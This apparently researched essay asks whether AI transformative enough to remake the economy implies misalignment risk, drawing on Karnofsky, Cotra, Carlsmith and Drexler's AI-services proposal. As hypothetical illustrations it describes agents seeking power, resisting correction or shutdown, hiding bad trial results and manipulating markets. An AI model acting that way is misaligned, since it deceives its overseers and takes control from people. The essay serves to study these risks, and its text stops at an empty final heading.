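# Whether transformative impact from tools and human-directed AI supports misalignment risk arguments

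## What "transformative AI" means and what a misalignment argument claims

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term classifies AI by its effects and leaves open how the systems work, how many there are and who decides what they do. Misalignment arguments are instead about systems that pursue objectives their designers did not intend, and their conclusion is that such systems may take power away from people. AI powerful enough to remake the economy need not be the sort that could turn on its makers. The industrial revolution came from steam engines, factories and railways, which had no objectives of their own, and an AI revolution might likewise come from software that people use and direct.

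### Defining AI by its effects

The term "transformative AI" comes from grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) laid the groundwork for a decision by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky asked which developments had mattered most in history and whether anything in AI could compare. He therefore roughly defined AI as transformative if it sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" those that farming and industrialisation brought about.

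Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and they tended to underestimate how large a change it describes. He suggested that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" might be partly to blame, since the phrase sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. In his charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the shift that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He added that developments in AI might lock in such a change decades before most of it arrives, much as the effects of industrialisation may have been all but guaranteed by 1810.

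Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky also gave a detailed one, which a technology meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

- AI systems that can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, "unaided by humans", in developing some other technology that becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
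- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. For example, a firm could build a system able to do most jobs but never deploy it widely, and a great transition could come from AI that needed human help throughout.

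The word "unaided" adds a limited kind of autonomy to a definition that is otherwise about effects. Karnofsky included the condition to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016, and he made it a test of what the systems could do alone. Human scientists might well keep working with them, and the two together might make faster progress. A system could also be able to carry out every step of research without choosing what the research is for. The surveillance and weapons clause doesn't include the word "unaided", so a system that sifts a whole population's messages might qualify, depending on how events played out, even if officials picked every target.

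Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", which all measure a system against the human mind. He thought AI might transform the world through a few domains while remaining poor at much of what people do. His examples include systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments. He counted such cases because their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because his forecasts depended on there being many paths to a transformation, not all of which require reproducing the functions of a human brain. Another complaint about the older terms was that they were vague. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed several incompatible uses of "AGI", one of which amounts to "you know, the big AI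 thing".

"Transformative" soon became vague too. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observed that consultants and the White House were applying the word to changes already under way in banking and business. They still preferred it to "AGI", which implies that only humanlike or very general systems call for concern, but they wanted to divide it into levels. Every level involves "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

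| Level | What changes | Historical analogue | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; automated decision-making |
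| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the bottom row of the table, which is the sense at issue in the dispute over misalignment. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a radical transformation could come from a single human-level intelligence or from many separate services that together cover all the tasks. History gives some support to the second possibility, since they found no clear evidence that any one technology has produced change on this scale alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, and AI is arguably a method that produces a cluster.

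In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky focused on one kind of AI that he thought could be transformative. He called it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and defined it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or a collection, and Karnofsky did not expect a single deliberate project to produce it. He expected different AIs to learn to write papers, critique blueprints or judge whether a result is original, while "manager" AIs allocated the work. Each type might have its own revenue model, and eventually the AIs together could do everything in research that used to need a person. The transformation would come from a feedback loop. The limited supply of human minds constrains innovation today, but if AI systems can produce ideas, including cheaper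 ways to make more such systems, research will increase the supply of researchers. Karnofsky chose the concept partly to avoid the "baggage" of the AGI debate, since he thought something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

Other writers have defined kinds of AI by even more extreme effects. "Prepotent" AI, for example, is AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humanity could not stop or reverse.

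### The bare misalignment argument

Carlsmith, whose report is among the most careful statements of the worry, declined to use transformation as his starting point. AI that disempowered all of humanity would certainly count as transformative, he noted, but that is "the result, not the cause". An argument for expecting the result has to say something about the systems that would produce it. Stripped down, the usual one runs like this:

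1. People will build AI systems that are very good at work that confers power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue objectives, guided by a model of the world.
3. Some of the objectives will be wrong, in that they lead to behaviour the designers did not intend.
4. Power helps with most objectives, right or wrong.
5. So some systems will seek power, and will work against the people who try to stop them.

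The third step needs a reason to think that a very capable system could have a bad objective, since one might hope that intelligence brings good sense with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis claims only that such combinations are possible, without estimating how likely they are. Karnofsky's account of PASTA is more useful for explaining how wrong objectives might arise. Developers train modern AI by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside it. A system might receive a positive training signal whenever its actions happen to increase the electric power under its control, because that often accompanies advancing technology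 or making money. It might then come to aim at electric power directly, and nobody might notice the difference until the system was already formidable.

The fourth step rests on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which he credited to earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Carlsmith's "power" is the general case, defined roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. That power is useful is nearly a truism under this definition. The substantive claim is that AI systems would recognize this and act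 on it, so Carlsmith limits his argument to systems that plan and that understand what power would do for them. Philosophers still dispute instrumental convergence. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and examines whether existing accounts can provide one.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, which is narrower than the common use of "misaligned" for anything an AI does badly. If a designer builds an AI to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudges a share's price, the designer did not intend the loss. But the system was trying to do the right thing, so its behaviour was incompetent rather than misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares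 the difference to that between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a given failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and doubts that the line will always be easy to draw.

Misalignment arguments focus on power-seeking because a capable AI system that wanted to keep its position would anticipate attempts to remove it and work to defeat them. Nuclear contamination also spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not adapt to defeat the clean-up.

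### One drug, four ways

Suppose a company wants to develop the first drug for a disease. AI could help in at least four ways, each of which might produce the same molecule.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI is a tool that returns an output for people to use and does not choose actions to bring about an outcome. For example, chemists give it a protein's structure, it returns a ranked list of molecules likely to bind to the protein, and the chemists decide which to make and test. The standard illustration is Google Maps, which computes and displays a route but does not drive the car. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the idea to discussions Karnofsky took part in during 2011. It became widely known through Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*,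 he agreed that general AI in the form of agents was dangerous but thought there was no need to build it. A tool may even write plans. If the chemists ask for a trial protocol and the system produces one, it has not planned in Carlsmith's sense, because it did not write the protocol to advance an objective of its own.

Alternatively, the company could buy a set of AI services that each perform a bounded task. One designs candidate molecules, another works out how to synthesise twenty of them and runs the laboratory robots that make them, and a third analyses the results. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that AI as a whole could reach superhuman breadth through such services, including services that develop new services. His proposal includes agents as one class of product among others. The synthesis service may well be an agent while it works, since it has to plan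 and adjust when a reaction fails, but its job ends once the molecules are made, and no system in the chain has the goal of developing the drug.

The company might instead hand the whole programme to one very capable system while people still direct it. The research director chooses the disease, sets the budget and the acceptable side effects, and decides whether a candidate goes into patients. Between those decisions, the system plans and carries out months of work. This is human-directed AI because people set the goals and make the main strategic choices, however much of the work they delegate.

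Finally, the company could give a system money, access to laboratories and the objective of getting an effective drug to market, and let it choose the strategy. The system decides which disease mechanism to attack, hires contractors, looks for further funding and deals with obstacles. Here the AI is an agent in the full sense used in the misalignment argument, with a broad objective, a long horizon and the freedom to choose its means. If its training has taught it to value regulatory approval more than patients' health, it may hide a bad trial result. That would be misaligned behaviour, whereas the tool that ranks a useless molecule first has only made a mistake.

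### What is at stake

Ten thousand such drugs would change the world just as much under any of the four arrangements, but the dangers would differ. In his essay on PASTA, Karnofsky warns that automated science could lead to devastating bioweapons or robot armies. People might use these for their own purposes, or AI systems might manipulate people into using them for the systems' ends. Either could end in extinction, but in the first case the AI would have done what its users asked.

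Avoiding agents therefore still leaves many risks. Gwern notes that people can misuse even a tool that its makers have successfully confined, and Drexler's report includes a chapter on the "ample risks" of AI services, including help for bad actors and seductive or addictive products. Carlsmith thinks people have a better chance of recovering from mistakes with these risks, because a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has and will not resist when people move to stop it. That makes it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened everyone.

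Who could prevent a catastrophe depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from what people do with obedient systems, prevention depends largely on governments, the firms that control access, and the institutions that police weapons and markets. If it comes from the systems' own objectives, prevention depends first on the developers who train and test them, and they need to succeed early because a capable system might resist correction later. Safeguards against one danger can leave the other in place, since checking a customer's licence does not stop an agent from concealing trial results, and an agent with no hidden aims would still design a poison for a customer who asked for one.

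## What the size of an effect leaves unproved

The claim that AI may escape human control does not follow from the claim that AI will transform the world, though it is easy to assume it does. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) introduces transformative AI as a "similar concept" to artificial superintelligence, then says current systems are not a major source of existential risk partly because they cannot yet "significantly transform the world". The same passage mentions that a system might do so by carrying out complex long-term plans or by inventing powerful new technologies. Carrying out plans is what an agent does, but design software could help invent a technology while its users decided what to build.

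An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Logicians show that an argument is invalid by building a countermodel, a possible situation, however unlikely, where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The conclusion here is only that misaligned AI *may* cause a catastrophe, so the countermodel has to be a world that AI has transformed and in which no AI system has objectives that could go wrong. A world where misaligned AI could have caused a catastrophe but didn't is not a countermodel, because the conclusion is still true there.

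### A transformed world without agents

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, about her draft forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Her working measure of transformation is a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. At that pace, the economy would double ten times in twenty-five years, making it about a thousand times larger.

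Suppose this happens because of three kinds of software. Translation tools let any engineer read any paper or manual and work with any other engineer. Design tools take a specification, such as a battery of a certain weight and cost, and return ranked blueprints with instructions for making them. Forecasting tools take a proposal, such as a new railway line, and return the odds that it will pay for itself. People write the specifications, choose among the blueprints and decide what to build, and the factories run on fixed programs, as automatic looms did. Some blueprints are for better chips and cheaper factory machinery, so each round of designs makes the next one better and easier to build.

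No AI in this world has an objective of its own. The design tool runs when someone enters a specification and stops once it has returned the blueprints. It doesn't try to stay switched on, and it has no reason to hide a flaw so that people will choose its design. Plenty could still go wrong. A bridge might fall because of a faulty blueprint, or a government might use the tools to design weapons and then use those weapons. But a misalignment catastrophe can't happen, even though the transformation has, so the inference from transformative impact to misalignment risk is invalid as it stands.

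It is somewhat plausible that tools and human-directed AI could transform the world. Carlsmith lists translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses among the tasks that don't seem to require planning or an understanding of power, at least at the performance levels of 2021. He allows that all or most of the work involved in automating advanced capabilities might be like this. Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for different AI futures, gives several examples of transformation without very advanced general AI. In one, narrow systems revolutionise energy production and end scarcity. In another, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule extremely stable, which would be a disaster even if every system did exactly what the state wanted. Drexler's proposal for AI services explains much more fully how a world without a single controlling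 agent might work.

One might object that people would be too slow. Firms in an economy that doubles every two and a half years couldn't wait for committees to compare blueprints, so they would let software choose, and the software would then be an agent. This may well be right, but it is a claim about competition and the limits of human attention, and it doesn't follow from the definition of transformative AI. It needs its own evidence as a bridging premise, a claim that connects transformative impact to danger from misaligned systems.

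### What the definition adds to each premise

The basic misalignment argument assumes that AI systems are goal-directed, have the wrong objectives and seek power, and that humans fail to correct them. Some versions also assume that the AI acts as a single agent. Evidence that AI has transformed the world supports some of these premises more than others.

A larger effect makes goal-directedness more likely but doesn't imply it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, thought that systems trained on short tasks could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. For example, a model could learn to handle customer service calls by predicting what a human representative would say, since a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. But Cotra suggested that a transformation could require abilities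 that natural selection shaped in creatures whose generations last for years, and that a model might therefore need to learn from tasks that take years to show a result. Systems that are good at such tasks seem more likely to make plans, so a larger effect is evidence that such systems were involved. The evidence is weak because the length of the tasks was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

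The word "unaided" in Karnofsky's detailed definition gives somewhat more support, because research done without human help probably needs some system to plan it.

The size of an effect does not show whether a single agent produced it. Cotra's definition covers one program or a set of them, and she chose it partly to avoid arguing over which it would be. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) treats AI as transformative if it breaks either of two long-standing patterns in industrialised countries: stable growth in output per person and a stable share of income going to labour. Both are measured across a whole economy and could look the same whether one system did the work or a million did, so economists have reason to be as neutral as Cotra. This gap weakens Carlsmith's argument less than some others, because he requires only that the power-seeking of many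 systems add up to the disempowerment of humanity.

The definition also leaves open whether the systems' objectives are wrong. An economy could grow just as fast with well-aligned systems as with badly aligned ones, at least until the bad ones misbehaved, so growth figures can't show how often training produces bad objectives. Wide use would put systems in more situations that their training did not cover, which would give any flaw more chances to appear. But customers tend to abandon products that visibly misbehave, so a system that has spread through the economy has presumably passed some test. Carlsmith worries that the test will be shallow, and that badly aligned systems will still be "superficially attractive to deploy".

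Arguments about power-seeking can go wrong by confusing having influence with seeking it. Transformative AI would almost certainly do work that gives somebody power, which is the first step of the bare misalignment argument. But steam engines also gave mill owners a great deal of power over weavers, and no engine sought it. If some AI systems were already strategic planners with ambitious objectives, a highly automated economy would give them more to seize, since software would control more of the factories and bank accounts. Whether there would be such planners is the point in dispute.

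Transformative impact does make humans more likely to fail at correction, though for reasons that have little to do with agency. When the economy changes ten times as fast, legislators have a tenth of the time to respond to each change, and firms that depend on an AI system will hesitate to switch it off. Better tools might also help people make corrections, and Carlsmith notes that systems without planning or strategic awareness may help to manage the risk from systems that have both. Prepotent AI is a special case, because its definition already includes humanity's inability to stop or reverse the change. Even so, that inability does not imply that the system resists correction. Farming tools do not resist correction, for example, but humanity could hardly have reversed the spread of farming once billions of people depended on it for food.

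### Putting numbers on the missing step

The gap is easier to see as a product of probabilities. Let T be the arrival of transformative AI, let A mean that the systems include strategic planners, and let M be a misalignment catastrophe. Then:

P(M) = P(T) × P(A|T) × P(M|A,T)

The middle term is the probability that strategic planners exist, given that AI is transformative. The last term is the probability of a catastrophe, given both.

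As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose two people agree on how likely a transformation is, with P(T) at 0.7, and on how dangerous strategic planners would be, with P(M|A,T) at 0.1. One thinks transformative AI would almost certainly include strategic planners and sets P(A|T) at 0.9. The other expects mostly tools and sets it at 0.2. The first person's probability of a misalignment catastrophe is 6.3%, four and a half times the second person's 1.4%. If the second person became certain that transformative AI was coming, their figure would rise only to 2%.

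So evidence that AI is advancing quickly can leave most of this disagreement unresolved. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who found that Cotra's forecast had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute (the computing power that goes into AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Faster growth is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, which raises P(T) for any given date, but it doesn't by itself show what share of the resulting systems will be strategic planners.

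The formula assumes that M requires both A and T. It is fairly safe to assume that M requires A, since the catastrophe in question is one that systems cause by strategically pursuing their own objectives. Whether M requires T depends on what counts as transformative. On Karnofsky's rough definition, an AI takeover is itself a transformation, so P(T) already includes the chance of one. Someone who became convinced that AI would seize power would therefore have to raise P(T), and it would be circular to then cite the higher P(T) as evidence for a takeover. Carlsmith's remark that transformation is the result and not the cause guards against this circularity.

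In the footnote where he makes that remark, Carlsmith adds that disempowerment doesn't require the economy to grow at any particular rate. If T means tenfold growth, AI systems could seize power before the economy had sped up at all. The formula would then leave out some of the risk, and we would have to add the cases where T is false:

P(not T) × P(A|not T) × P(M|A, not T)

With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, this adds 0.3 percentage points to the total. The amount is small, but it means that the danger misalignment arguments describe does not require very fast growth.

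### Carlsmith's use of Cotra's forecast

Carlsmith comes close to inferring A from T. His argument is about systems that combine advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness, and he needed to estimate the chance that building them would be possible and affordable by 2070. He offered "a few quick data points", the first being that Cotra's model gave transformative AI a more than 65% chance by that date. His own estimate for the systems in his argument was about 65%.

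Cotra's definition specifies only impact, so her forecast has little to do with planning. Filan pointed out that the definition was agnostic about what the program looks like or does, and asked whether this made it hard to think about concretely. Cotra agreed that it had this drawback but said the definition was "intentionally agnostic about everything else" apart from impact. The world of translation, design and forecasting tools would fully meet her definition.

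Her forecast is about something more specific, a single trained model, which she used as a proxy because she could estimate its cost. Copies of this model, used everywhere, would be enough to bring about the transformation, and she asked when developers would be able to afford the computation to train it. To judge how large the model would have to be, she started from a virtual human that could do the range of things a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought a transformative model could be somewhat less capable overall but would still have to automate a wide variety of tasks.

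This makes Carlsmith's step more reasonable. People who work remotely run projects, negotiate and revise their plans, so a developer who could train something close to a virtual worker could probably train a planner as well. Carlsmith was also asking only whether the systems would be feasible. He has a separate premise that there would be strong incentives to build them, and he doesn't use Cotra's figure to support it.

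Still, a model could satisfy the proxy without being a strategic planner. Cotra's central estimates of the computation needed ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), depending on the length of the tasks the model had to learn from. The models that need the least computation learn from short tasks, where planning seems least necessary, and developers could afford to train them soonest. Some of the probability that Cotra gave to transformative AI by 2070 therefore comes from the models that are least likely to be strategic planners. She also told Filan that a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do so by itself. In that case, T would arrive early and provide little evidence about A.

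Her forecast is therefore fair evidence that strategic planners will become feasible, though much more because of what she modelled than because of what she called it. A reader who looked only at the headline figure and treated it as the probability of strategic planners would be setting P(A|T) close to 1, perhaps without noticing.

### How often the assumption goes unstated

Carlsmith at least makes agency an explicit condition, which seems to be unusual in the academic literature. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in peer-reviewed writing on existential risk from AI. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and screening for relevance, they had 81 papers, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. The reviewers examined how the papers defined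 AI, connected it to risk, and handled time and probability, as well as what background conditions the papers discussed.

The reviewers found that almost no paper adequately addressed the material, institutional and economic conditions that AI depends on, such as investment and access to chips. The papers tended to treat AI as a stand-alone autonomous agent and assume that its capabilities would keep increasing. Many defined dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness, and the reviewers complained that authors tended to assume these states without showing how AI could attain them. One author divided the short term from the long term at the point where AI would become self-conscious.

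The argument doesn't require consciousness. Carlsmith's planners need objectives and a model of the world, and they could have both without any inner experience. A paper that relies on consciousness to explain why a capable system would be dangerous has to defend a harder claim than necessary, and it still has to explain where the bad objectives come from.

The review is limited evidence about the wider debate. Bareis and his co-authors describe the patterns in general terms and don't count how many of the 81 papers assume agency without defending it. They are also open critics of the field, who accuse some of the papers of "almost messianic confidence". They left out the blogs, books and commentaries that, as they acknowledge, dominate the debate, so their findings may not apply to the most careful versions of the argument. An unstated assumption might also be true. Still, the review suggests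 that academic authors often start by assuming an autonomous agent, and so never discuss P(A|T).

### What the definitions were for

People who define AI by its impact mostly wanted to forecast when something enormous might happen and decide how much to prepare for it, so it would be unfair to blame them for any of this. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method for general readers, says that the sooner AI could automate science, the sooner the world could change radically, and the more important it is to think now about making that change go well.

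Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy most needed to know whether transformative AI within ten to twenty years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. If it was, the funder would put more money into AI risk and could make more specific bets about which institutions and technical methods would matter. If the plausible dates were forty to eighty years away, slower and broader work would make more sense, perhaps with high school students, since the relevant researchers might still be children or not yet born. A funder can make this choice without knowing whether the systems will be agents. A definition that required agency would have made the forecast less useful for this choice, because it would have excluded other transformations that a funder should prepare for.

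Convergence Analysis gives much the same defence. It chose transformative AI as its milestone partly because the concept doesn't depend on any specific form of AI. It then addressed agency separately. Corin Katzke, writing for Convergence, simplified Carlsmith's argument to two claims, that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic transformative AI will seek power. He treated both as open questions and outlined four scenarios that depend on the answers.

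Cotra also made her case about misalignment separately from her forecast. Her later essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that the easiest path likely leads to an AI takeover unless developers take specific steps to prevent it. Her claim is about how developers will probably build the systems, so the size of the transformation would not be enough to establish it.

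The defence works only if people use a forecast of transformative AI to decide how urgently to prepare, not what to prepare for. A funder choosing between research on deceptive AI systems and better defences against engineered viruses also needs to know how likely strategic planners are, and two funders with the same forecast could reasonably choose differently. Katzke's suggestions vary in the same way, from not building transformative AI, to developing defences against agentic systems, to concentrating on other threats.

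## The case that AI services can transform the world without goal-seeking agents

A world transformed by translation, design and forecasting tools only has to be possible to serve as a countermodel. Drexler, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought AI development was already heading towards roughly this kind of world, and that it could reach superhuman ability in every field without relying on a general-purpose agent. He wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Many of them equated advanced AI with a powerful agent, and he saw a growing gap between that picture and the AI that companies were building. He called his alternative comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

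### How research turns into general ability

Drexler begins by noting that AI systems are products of research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks. Engineers devise training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs, ask customers what they need, test prototypes and monitor products in use. None of these tasks needs a worker who can do everything.

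If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate the tasks of AI research too, since people do them. By 2019, researchers had already used machine learning to find better network structures and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but pointed out that even partial automation speeds up research, including research on how to automate more of it.

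The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1966, suggesting that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined one machine rewriting itself, but Drexler describes a loop spread across a whole industry. One service proposes a network design, another trains it and another looks for flaws, producing a better component that anyone can use. No program has to modify itself, because a finished system can stay fixed while a separate process collects data from millions of copies and builds the next version. He thinks people overlook this possibility because learning and competence come together in humans. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, but AI developers routinely separate the two by releasing systems that have stopped learning.

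As services multiply, they cover more of what people want done. If no service exists for a task, a client can ask for one, because building new services is itself a service. Drexler regards this as general intelligence, which he understands as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The "comprehensive" in CAIS therefore means much the same as the "general" in AGI, but only the whole collection of services needs to be general, not any single service. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares this to physical technology. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, each far better at its job than a body.

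Drexler expects the automation of AI research to approach completeness, and thinks basic research could run very fast with relatively little human guidance. People would guide the development of applications, where their wishes determine what counts as a good product. Alexander also wrote that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice, which understates how much automation Drexler expects.

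Agents in this scheme are products, such as self-driving cars, and Drexler expects clients to want many other agents with limited tasks. He sees no practical need for an AGI agent, meaning a single system with general abilities and broad goals that can also rewrite itself. Such a system would need all the abilities of the services, but developers could not test its parts separately or use one part to check another. Anyone able to build it could more easily build the services. Customers might still prefer agents, but that is a separate dispute about competition.

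Drexler describes this as how developers work and recommends that they continue, because it is safer. His recommendation could be sound even if developers stop working this way.

### Tasks with an end

Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. Each job begins with a text in one language and ends with a text in another. The task is bounded, meaning that its scope, duration and use of resources are limited. It is also episodic, meaning that each job is separate and nothing that happens afterwards affects how the system's work on it is evaluated.

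Translation is a good test because doing it well takes so much knowledge. A translator of a chemistry textbook needs some chemistry, and a translator of jokes needs to know what people find funny. Drexler describes a Google system that could translate between twelve pairs of languages with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than a system for a single pair. Researchers found that its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar across languages, which suggested that it represented meaning in a form largely independent of language. It still only produced translations, and a future system might likewise know more psychology than any human and use it only to translate the dialogue in a novel well.

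Developers train AI services for quality and efficiency, so any computing power spent on something else is waste. Drexler therefore thinks that stronger optimisation for a bounded task tends to remove irrelevant planning. Many people have the opposite intuition, that stronger optimisation makes a system more likely to act outside its role.

His other reason comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If almost any goal can be combined with great intelligence, Drexler argues, a superhuman intelligence could have the goal of translating one sentence in the next two seconds. Power is useless for that goal, since finding more computers would take longer than the job. The system also has no reason to protect itself, because its goal doesn't depend on its existing afterwards. This limits how far instrumental convergence applies. Bostrom's wording allows for the limit, since he refers to a wide range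 of goals and assumes that the agent's goals concern the future.

A task can be unbounded even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess might try to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no limit on time or materials. The task needs such limits, and they have to be part of what the system is optimising for. If a chess program optimises only the quality of its move, extra computers would still help it within a one-minute deadline.

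The orthogonality thesis doesn't show whether developers will end up with bounded systems or dangerous ones. The case for bounded systems therefore also depends on the argument from efficiency, which is most convincing where planning ahead is wasteful. If planning improves a system's scores during training, the same pressure for efficiency will preserve it. Drexler gives the example of someone using reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error with a numerical score, to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, and giving the system access to the internet. The system might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Because the task was never bounded, performing it efficiently would not make the system safe.

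### Which premises Drexler rejects

Drexler's claim is narrower than a denial that dangerous AI agents will exist. Comparing his views with the premises of the misalignment argument makes this clear.

| Premise | Drexler's position |
|---|---|
| AI will do work that confers power | Accepts it |
| Superhuman ability requires general, goal-seeking agents | Denies it |
| Somebody will build such agents | Thinks it likely unless people prevent it, though they have little practical reason to do it |
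| The agents might have the wrong objectives | Accepts it |
| Power helps with most objectives | Accepts it for open-ended goals and denies it for bounded tasks |
| People will face such agents without comparable help | Doubts it, because advanced services will or could come first |

He also denies that a collection of services must behave like one big agent, which is a separate dispute. He calls agency optional, but people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Comprehensive services would include building a misaligned agent for anyone who asked.

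He gives a reason to think that transformation could come before strategic planners do, but his argument leaves P(A|T), the chance that a world with transformative AI contains such planners, well above zero. He also gives a reason to lower P(M|A,T), the chance of catastrophe once both have arrived, since people could use services of superhuman quality to design agents carefully, watch them and contain the ones that go wrong. This second reason holds only if the services arrive long enough before the agents for people to prepare.

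### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Karnofsky had proposed building tools instead of agents seven years earlier, in his critique of the Singularity Institute, and gave Google Maps as an example. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread, quotes his remark that the program has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. An observer could invent a utility function to fit its behaviour, but no such function drives it. He thought a far more capable AI could work the same way, for example by scoring possible designs or policies and explaining the results to people, who would then decide what to do.

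He distinguished this from the older idea of an "oracle", a superintelligence confined to a box and allowed only to answer questions. In the versions he had seen, an oracle has its own goals and people hope to keep it from acting on them. A tool has no such goals, so there is nothing to confine. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, granted that the institute had not yet addressed the point about tools in clear argumentative writing.

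Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by whether a system advises or acts, while Drexler defines services by whether their tasks are bounded. A welding robot acts, so it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but its task is bounded, so it is a service in Drexler's. A program that ranks fifty-year strategies for a company is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it only advises, yet it has to reason about the distant future and who will hold power in it.

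Route planners and translation programs are still tools, and so is a language model (a system trained to predict text) when it only answers a question. But developers have connected language models to browsers and other software, in a loop that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next one. The difference between recommending a step and taking it can then be a small amount of ordinary code. Tools remain possible, but anyone with access to a very capable one may be able to turn it into an agent with little extra work.

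In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a more specific design called Scientist AI. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly, so if several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects all of them. The system is meant to explain the world, while developers train ordinary chatbots to imitate and please people. That training could teach the chatbots to pursue goals or to deceive.

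Bengio and his co-authors suggest that researchers could use such a system to speed up science, and that it could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Like Drexler's security services, the guardrail is meant for a world where somebody builds agents anyway. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, so it has much less of a track record than translation software or route planning.

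Alexander pointed out that human thinking involves choices at every level, from where to point the eyes to which book to read and whose advice to seek. AI had achieved impressive results without making such choices in an agentic way, but he wondered whether systems that could direct their own thinking would eventually do better than those that could not. His doubt was about services, but it applies at least as much to an artificial scientist, which would have to do some planning to decide which experiment would be most informative. It might still plan only to answer one question, in which case Drexler's point about bounded tasks would help.

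### Long projects

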